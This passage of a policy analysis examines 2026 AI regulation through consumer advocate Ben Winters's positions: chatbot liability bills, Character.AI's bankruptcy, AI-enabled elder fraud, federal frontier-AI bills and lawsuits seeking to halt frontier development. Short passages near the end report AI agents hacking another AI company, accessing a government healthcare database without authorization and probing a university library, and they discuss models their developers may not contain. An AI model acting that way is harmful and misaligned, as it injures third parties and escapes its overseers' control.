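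By July 2026, according to Winters, legislators in nine states had introduced versions of the bill, and Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar had introduced one in the US House. No state is known to have enacted it. New Jersey's A5607 passed its first Assembly committee 5–1–1 on October 19 and was still before the appropriations committee in mid-November, according to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026). Giella writes that A5607 makes the $5,000 a civil penalty and would let users sue for actual damages and legal costs.

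### Speech, innovation and conflicting rules

Industry groups have challenged earlier technology laws in court, and the bill's drafters say they wrote it to survive a constitutional challenge. EPIC warned Maryland lawmakers that a different chatbot bill, H.B. 952, might be struck down on First Amendment grounds. Limits on selling data look safest. Liability for what a chatbot tells someone is more open to challenge, because courts have been reluctant to treat information as a defective product. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the publisher of a mushroom guide whose readers had eaten poisonous mushrooms.

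Unlike a book, a chatbot composes its reply for one person and keeps adapting to them. CFA relied on *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide that a federal judge allowed to proceed in May 2025. CFA said the ruling affirmed that Character.AI's model is a product and that First Amendment rights do not apply to its output. But the judge decided only that the case could continue, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so those questions remain open.

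The innovation objection is mainly about strict liability. A firm that tests its chatbot carefully would still pay for every injury it causes, and a small firm might decide not to offer one. The usual defense of strict liability is that the company can prevent injuries, insure against them and spread the cost through its prices, and the user cannot. Winters and colleagues add that the bill "does not outlaw chatbots" and should encourage safer ones. A milder New Jersey bill, A5090, sets penalties of $20,000 per violation but gives companies a defense if they made reasonable efforts to prevent the violation.

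Companies also complain of conflicting state rules. Legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and Fryc (2026) described an "increasingly fragmented compliance landscape" in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*. Winters told the Senate that this "patchwork" does not justify stopping states from regulating, and that Congress can set a strong national minimum if their laws conflict. He opposed preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, and cited Representatives Obernolte and Trahan's AI bill, introduced days earlier, as a current risk. Ross Barnes, an AI consultant whom Giella interviewed, expects companies to "build to the strictest standard".

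A national minimum would still let states set different rules above it, and even a shared model does not guarantee uniform rules. Providers could keep chat logs for up to ten years under the January text, five under the June text, and generally two under New Jersey's bill. A company could still comply with all three by deleting logs after two years, which supports Barnes's point. Conflicts would be harder to resolve where no single design could satisfy all the rules, and Winters gave no example of how Congress should resolve one.

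### When the defendant cannot pay

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, two years after Google had valued it at $2.7 billion. The company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI offered its assets "free and clear" of existing claims, which meant that people with claims against it would have to seek payment from what was left of the old company, not from the buyer of its technology. Disney had asked Character.AI to file for this reason, according to a WIRED report that Park (2026) summarized in *Disney Wants Character.AI’s Tech Without Its Lawsuits*. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval.

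Under the People-First bill, fixed damages for 10,000 users with one privacy violation each would come to $50 million. Raising the amount would not help those users if the company couldn't pay. A startup that expects to fail before anyone wins a judgment also has little financial reason to prevent injuries. The bill doesn't require providers to carry insurance.

The bill does give injured users more defendants who might be able to pay. Any distributor counts as a provider, and a buyer that relaunched the service would be liable for new injuries. In *Garcia*, the judge kept Google and Character.AI's founders in the case alongside the company. The bill's privacy rules could also help, because they ban the sale of chat logs with no exception for bankruptcy. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, as TechSpot reported in November 2026. A judge might still have to decide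 whether a state ban could block a sale under federal bankruptcy law.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation concluded that prevention should come first. In the group's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), policy analyst Allie Maloney asked Congress to make chatbot companies test their products for dangers to minors and fix foreseeable ones, with lawsuits as a backstop. The safety section of the People-First bill does some of this. The catastrophic-risk case for duties before release relies on similar reasoning, since no developer could compensate the victims of a mass-casualty event, and Character.AI became insolvent when the scale of harm was much smaller.

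### The Senate testimony on fraud

Winters submitted his testimony to the Senate Committee on Aging on July 27, 2026. Losses that Americans reported to the FBI rose from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $6.9 billion in 2021, $12.5 billion in 2023 and $20.87 billion in 2025. People over 60 reported more than $7.7 billion of the 2025 total, an average of $38,000 each. Because many victims never report, CFA estimates that the true 2025 total was up to $148.2 billion, including over $54 billion from people over 60.

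The reported figures cover online scams whether or not the scammer used AI. Losses nearly doubled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Growth then slowed to 81 percent over the next two years and 67 percent over the two after that, though the dollar increases kept getting larger. These totals cannot show how much AI added, although Winters may be right to compare it to kerosene on a fire that was already burning. His estimate of unreported losses is also shaky. He writes that true losses are 7 to 25 times the reported ones, or roughly $146 billion to $522 billion, but the figure he gives as a maximum is near the bottom of that range.

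Winters has better evidence about what the tools make possible. CFA got ChatGPT to write scam text messages aimed at someone with suspected dementia. Voice cloning lets a scammer impersonate a relative, and a single call can involve several legitimate businesses, which are part of what CFA calls the "scam stack".

A scammer can clone a young man's voice from a video and use it to phone his grandmother and ask for bail money. Consumer Reports found in 2025 that most of the major voice-cloning services it assessed lacked basic safeguards, such as checking that the person had agreed to the cloning, and CFA has asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate one provider, Speechify. Officials could argue that supplying a tool for fraud without such checks is an unfair practice. But in December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI tool could produce unlimited fake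 reviews, which suggests that the agency is less willing to pursue toolmakers. Winters wants Congress to require authentication and consent before a company lets users clone a voice. This would not stop someone who runs open-source software on their own computer.

The scammer may also have bought the grandmother's details from a data broker. Existing law can be used against a broker in an extreme case, as when Epsilon agreed in 2021 to pay victims $127.5 million after selling lists of vulnerable older people to scammers. Winters says no federal law restrains the industry as a whole. He proposes data minimization, strict limits on brokers and a private right of action. These rules would apply before anyone could trace a list to a crime.

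Scam callers who disguise their number to defraud people are already breaking federal law, but officials have to find them first. Winters includes caller-ID spoofers in the scam stack, but his legislative list has no specific measure on telephone networks. His proposals on how scams reach people focus on paid advertising, through bills such as the bipartisan SCAM Act. CFA is also using existing law against scam advertising. In April 2026 it sued Meta on behalf of Facebook users in Washington, alleging that the company knowingly allowed scam advertisements.

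If the grandmother wires the money herself, she may be unable to recover it, because federal protection for bank customers mainly covers transfers they did not authorize. Winters supports the STOP Act, which the House Financial Services Committee approved 51–0 and which would let banks briefly hold suspicious payments. The receiving bank, for example, may notice that an account has suddenly begun to collect money from strangers. Winters wants banks to decide by the end of the next business day so that innocent customers do not lose access to their accounts for long. He also suggests that the sending and receiving banks could share liability for losses, which would help when a hold comes too late.

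Once a victim has paid a scammer, the chance of recovering the money depends mostly on speed. An FBI team can freeze about half of the money at risk if a case reaches it quickly enough, but only 642 of more than 201,000 elder-fraud complaints in 2025 reached the team. Winters recommends a central reporting site and more money for enforcement. He would also end a tax rule that can make victims pay tax on money they lost to a scam.

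Most of these measures would work against a human impersonator as well as a cloned voice. But Winters also wants to regulate AI agents, programs that can operate a person's device for them, before harm from them is common. He admits that these tools "have not come to fruition entirely yet" but asks Congress to "get ahead of the risks" with rules that make agents act in the user's interest.

### Industry and the state bills

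Winters wants states to remain free to act, but he also thinks companies weaken the policies states produce. In the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Privacy & AI Update #2* (2025), he described a January hearing at which legislators from several states discussed AI bills from Connecticut and Texas and a draft framework that others could use. He wrote that the "vast majority" of the invited witnesses were industry representatives who suggested ways to weaken the policies. Winters also testified, along with Consumer Reports, EPIC, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the AFL-CIO, and pointed out loopholes that would hurt consumers.

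A month later, in the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA State AI & Privacy Update #4* (2025), he called HB 2094, which Virginia's legislature had just passed, "full of loopholes, loose definitions, and more". He did not list the loopholes there or say who had asked for them. The bill did not become law because Governor Glenn Youngkin, who considered it too strict, vetoed it in March 2025.

Youngkin's reasons were close to the industry's. He objected that a rigid framework could not keep up with the technology and would most burden startups without large legal departments. He also said that existing laws, including those on discrimination and privacy, already protected consumers. CFA's therapist complaint also rested on the premise that existing laws cover new technology, but Winters and colleagues present their chatbot bill as a way to complement those laws when enforcers need another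 tool.

McQue (2026) provided more direct evidence of industry drafting in September 2026. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* reported that technology companies were trying to write state safety rules to exempt some of their key products. Companies can fairly reply that asking for changes is a normal part of lawmaking and that a badly written bill protects nobody. EPIC itself told Maryland that H.B. 952 would be "unworkable" without amendments. But EPIC asked for the bill to cover more chatbots and require testing, while the exemptions McQue describes would leave out important products.

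## 2026: the response to federal frontier-AI proposals

Congress can bar states from passing chatbot laws. In 2026 the White House and members of both parties proposed national rules for AI, and Winters judged these proposals largely by how much power they would leave to states and enforcement agencies.

### The White House framework

The White House released its first national policy framework for AI in March. Winters responded the same day, in the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Comment on White House National AI Policy Framework*. He called the framework "light on substance" and said it put the profits of large technology companies ahead of ordinary people. He was encouraged that the administration wanted to protect people from AI-generated scams and minors from data abuse, but he thought its position on preemption and enforcement outweighed this. He asked for more money for federal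 and state consumer protection agencies, which he said the administration had "done nothing but cut and hamstring".

A new rule against voice-cloning scams would do little for victims if Congress also blocked state laws and the FTC had too few staff to bring cases. Winters told the Senate in July that enforcement had weakened, citing the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's decision to drop cases worth an estimated $3.5 billion and the FTC's decision to abandon an investigation into a data breach at MGM's casinos. He said the administration was letting technology companies escape accountability "as planned" in the framework.

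The dates only partly support him, because two of his examples came before the framework. CFA was already criticizing the MGM decision in March 2025, and the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, the maker of the fake-review tool, in December 2025. The FTC attributed the Rytr decision to an earlier White House document, the AI Action Plan. Both decisions are better evidence of the administration's general attitude than of the framework's effects. His more recent example was an FTC policy statement on AI accuracy, proposed in July 2026, which he thought would help companies avoid "simple chatbot rules".

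### The draft Great American AI Act

In June, Winters turned to a draft bill that dealt directly with frontier models, written by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. As Schonander and MacCarthy (2026) explain in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, would write voluntary standards for these models, and Congress would provide $100 million a year to test them. Before releasing a new model, a developer would have to write and carry out a plan for dealing with its risks, with the aim of reducing catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

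In the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the “Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026”* (2026), Winters rejected the draft. He said it would create a "weak and convoluted regulatory state" in which AI companies could do what they liked "with impunity". He added that in many cases it would stop states from protecting their residents against harms "they are actually experiencing".

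Winters had some reason to call the draft weak, since the federal standards would be voluntary and developers would write their own plans. But "impunity" is too strong, because developers would have to carry out those plans. His complaint about state law is harder to assess because he did not say which state laws he thought the draft would displace. If it displaced only those on catastrophic risk, it would threaten California's SB 53 but not a state's chatbot or fraud laws. A broader clause could also block state versions of the People-First Chatbot Bill. Schonander and MacCarthy, who support the draft, do not discuss its effect on the states.

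Winters asked Congress to advance other bills rather than amend the draft. Those bills covered privacy, AI-generated scams, liability for dangerous chatbots, data centers and surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to set a different price for each customer. None of these subjects is specific to frontier models, and he did not say in the statement what Congress should do about mass casualties or loss of control.

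He also said that Congress already had strong bipartisan bills to choose from. This was true of the SCAM Act on fraudulent advertising, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in February. The federal People-First bill, introduced a month after his statement, had two Democratic sponsors. Its support outside Congress was broader, and the Consumer Federation of America (2026) listed the American Federation of Teachers, the Institute for Family Studies and Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House science office, among the bill's backers.

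### "Kitchen table" policy in a month of warnings

By September 22, the Consumer Federation of America (CFA) had published a broader program, *Kitchen Table AI Policy*. In American politics, "kitchen table" issues are those families discuss at home, such as bills and health care. CFA built the program around "privacy, personal autonomy, fairness, safety, affordability, and sanity". It argued that AI is "not ungovernable" and that it was time to focus on the "very real damage AI companies are doing today". CFA presented the program as the federation's own, so its wording can't be attributed to Winters.

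The public debate that month was about much larger risks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), published on September 10, described a divide between most people, who found AI only modestly useful, and many of those building it, who worried that it could severely damage or destroy humanity. Insiders at Anthropic had just warned publicly that AI could end humanity this decade. Nine days later, the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on a suit accusing the four companies of unlawfully agreeing to slow AI development.

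CFA's call to focus on present damage implies that attention had gone elsewhere, which is close to the distraction argument. But CFA and the insiders may have meant different things by control. A government can control a company by fining it, ordering it to change a product or making it pay victims, but the company may still not know how to make a very capable model reliably follow instructions. CFA could therefore be right that AI companies are governable without addressing the insiders' fear.

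### Agents and surveillance pricing

On October 13, Winters wrote again about current commercial risks in the Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends*. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that OpenAI had begun rolling out Dots, a system of autonomous agents in ChatGPT, at the start of the month. Winters called agents a "dream scenario for surveillance pricing" because they get more data, trust and access, and "even less responsibility".

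Suppose a woman asks an agent to book a flight to her father's funeral. The agent can read her messages, so it has the date she must arrive, and it may also have the prices she paid for earlier trips. If the agent's maker shares this information with the airline, the airline can work out that she will accept a high fare. She is unlikely to notice, because she used the agent to avoid comparing fares herself. This example illustrates how the practice could work and is not evidence that companies do it.

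Winters told the Senate in July that an agent should act in the user's interest, protect sensitive information, and avoid exposing older users to manipulative third parties or to scams in which someone takes over their device. In *How Do We Stop AI Agents*, an op-ed that the Groundwork Collaborative shared, Lindsay Owens similarly wants agents to meet fiduciary standards, which require an adviser to put the client first. She thinks these standards are necessary but probably not enough without antitrust enforcement and privacy law.

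Both proposals mainly protect the person using the agent. An agent could serve its user perfectly and still harm someone else, for example by breaking into a ticket seller's computers to find a cheaper seat. Someone focused on catastrophic risk would worry about much worse harms of this kind to people who never chose to use an agent.

### Acting before the harm

Lawsuits usually follow an injury, and some injuries cannot be undone. Even a generous judgment after a mass-casualty attack would not help the people who died. An opinion article in Common Dreams raises a similar problem with present harms, in this case automated decisions about low-income people. It points out that existing legal claims are often available only after the harm, offer limited relief and cost more than many people can afford.

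Winters's proposals partly address this, since consent checks for voice cloning, safety assessments for chatbots and holds on suspicious payments could all prevent injuries. In his testimony he wrote that speed is often "the difference between recovery and irreversible loss", but he was talking about stolen money, which a bank can protect by delaying a wire transfer for a day. Nobody can recall a pathogen once it is released, so a developer would have to find out beforehand whether its model could help someone make one.

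Consumer Reports, another consumer group, offers a better reply in *CR Publishes Artificial Intelligence Policy Recommendations*. It asks companies that create risky tools to assess them and make changes based on what they find. It also wants developers to be liable if they don't take appropriate precautions against malicious use, which could include getting help with a weapon.

One could also reply, though Winters does not, that the threat of a large judgment makes companies careful in advance. But the threat deters only harms a company expects to be able to pay for, and Character.AI's bankruptcy filing in October 2026 showed how quickly a company can run out of money.

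### Models inside a laboratory

Consumer law applies more readily to products for sale than to models that a company is still testing or uses only for its own research. Deception law requires a misleading claim to customers, and the People-First bill covers only chatbots. Yet some frontier harms are already present. Swenson (2026) mentions in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that AI agents OpenAI was evaluating hacked into another AI company in July 2026.

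The best reply is that officials are already trying to use consumer law to control development. In June the Florida Department of Legal Affairs sued OpenAI under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, alleging that ChatGPT had helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides and addicted minors. In September the state sought an order stopping OpenAI from building new models unless outsiders supervised the work. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), which relies on Reuters, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had added safeguards.

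This is a remarkable result for a suit that began over a chatbot already on sale, but OpenAI may have had other reasons to pause. Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, and a judge could accept that ChatGPT hurt people but still deny the state the power to supervise the training of its successors. Other cases focused more on the product itself. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, and Bernard and Hendrix found that many of these states' claims resembled claims that states had recently settled with Meta.

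Officials also need to know what happens inside a laboratory before they can act. On October 14, the FTC demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic provide documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites. Connecticut's new AI law protects whistleblowers who work on frontier models and relies on an existing consumer statute, the state's unfair trade practices law, for enforcement, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models*.

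Winters himself makes none of these replies. His July proposal for agents covers tools that companies "market". He asked for enforcement money to pursue "upstream actors", but his examples, such as voice-cloning services and payment systems, were businesses that already provide something scammers can use.

### Can Congress pass both?

Schonander and MacCarthy want Congress to pass two laws, one on frontier models and catastrophic risk and the other on harm to consumers from automated decisions. As examples, they offer the Obernolte–Trahan draft for the first and the Algorithmic Accountability Act, reintroduced by Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Yvette Clarke, for the second. The act would require companies that use automated decision systems to assess the systems' effects and try to remove or reduce any that could seriously harm a consumer. The FTC would enforce it.

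They think Section 230 was a mistake and don't want AI companies to get a similar exemption. They would leave energy use and jobs for later, since a narrower package is more likely to win votes from both parties. They see no reason to choose between the two bills, because the bills cover different systems and harms.

This is a strong answer to anyone who thinks Congress must choose between addressing present harms and catastrophic ones. Winters's main reply, as he told the Senate, is that federal law should create "floors instead of ceiling" and give AI developers no new immunity. He can accept two laws and still oppose a frontier bill that takes power from the states. If the draft had blocked state chatbot laws, consumers could have lost protection even if Congress had passed a consumer bill alongside it.

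But Winters objected to more than preemption; otherwise he could have asked Congress to remove that part of the draft. In July he told senators that passing any one of his dozen recommendations would be "better than the status quo". He did not explain why the same reasoning would not favor a weak frontier law that left state law alone. One possible reason is that Congress might pass the weak law and decide it had done enough about AI, but he did not argue this in his June statement.

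Winters's criticism of enforcement also applies to this proposal, though he did not direct it there. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would depend on the FTC, which he calls "distracted" and under political control. He usually wants injured people to be able to sue as well. The two bills also would not cover most of what he asked for in June. Schonander and MacCarthy favor a comprehensive privacy law, but as an addition to the package.

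### Consumer law and a halt to frontier development

On November 12, four nonprofits brought the two framings together in a California court. The consumer group Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. According to Bot Mutiny, they call five practices unlawful:

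- letting AI systems improve themselves over and over;
- trying to build artificial general intelligence, or a superintelligence that would surpass people;
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe;
- releasing models that break into other people's computers;
- releasing models that their developers may be unable to contain.

The fourth practice resembles an ordinary legal wrong with identifiable victims. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that AI agents gained unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database and tried to hack a university's digital library. The second practice is much harder to fit into consumer law because it concerns building a kind of system, whether or not it has hurt anyone. A judge could accept the hacking claim and still reject the one about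 superintelligence.

Under this law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. According to Swenson, the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats these models pose. They also argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of their property, including computer systems.

Much of their case rests on statements by the companies' leaders, including Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI's future goes very badly. Here a consumer group uses such warnings as evidence that the companies knew of the danger, whereas some critics had treated them as a way for companies to gain influence or avoid rules. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter* had also attacked the companies'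 motives after they warned of widespread AI-enabled cyberattacks, so the group could doubt their sincerity and still take the danger seriously.

CFA is not a plaintiff, but that is little evidence of whether Winters supports the suit. The plaintiffs seek a remedy that goes well beyond what he asked of Congress in July, when he told senators that acting against bad behavior "doesn't ban any technologies". The court had not ruled by November 13.

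### The frontier bills in December

Democrats won back control of Congress in the November midterm elections, and CFA responded with a *Blueprint for a Consumer-First Congress*. By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None of the three is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

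The federal proposals differ in how they would control developers. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so Winters's complaint about weak rules could still partly apply to it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could examine models that no customer has used.

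All three bills meet the condition on state law that Winters set in July, because none would override stronger state laws. A state could keep its own chatbot rules while the federal government tested frontier models. His June criticism was of an earlier text, so it does not necessarily apply to these bills. There is no evidence that he or CFA brought about the change.

Only the SAFE AI Act is reported to add a new form of liability. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. For example, if an agent broke into a hospital's computers without being told to, the hospital could have a claim even if it wasn't the developer's customer. The People-First bill would instead compensate a chatbot's users. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
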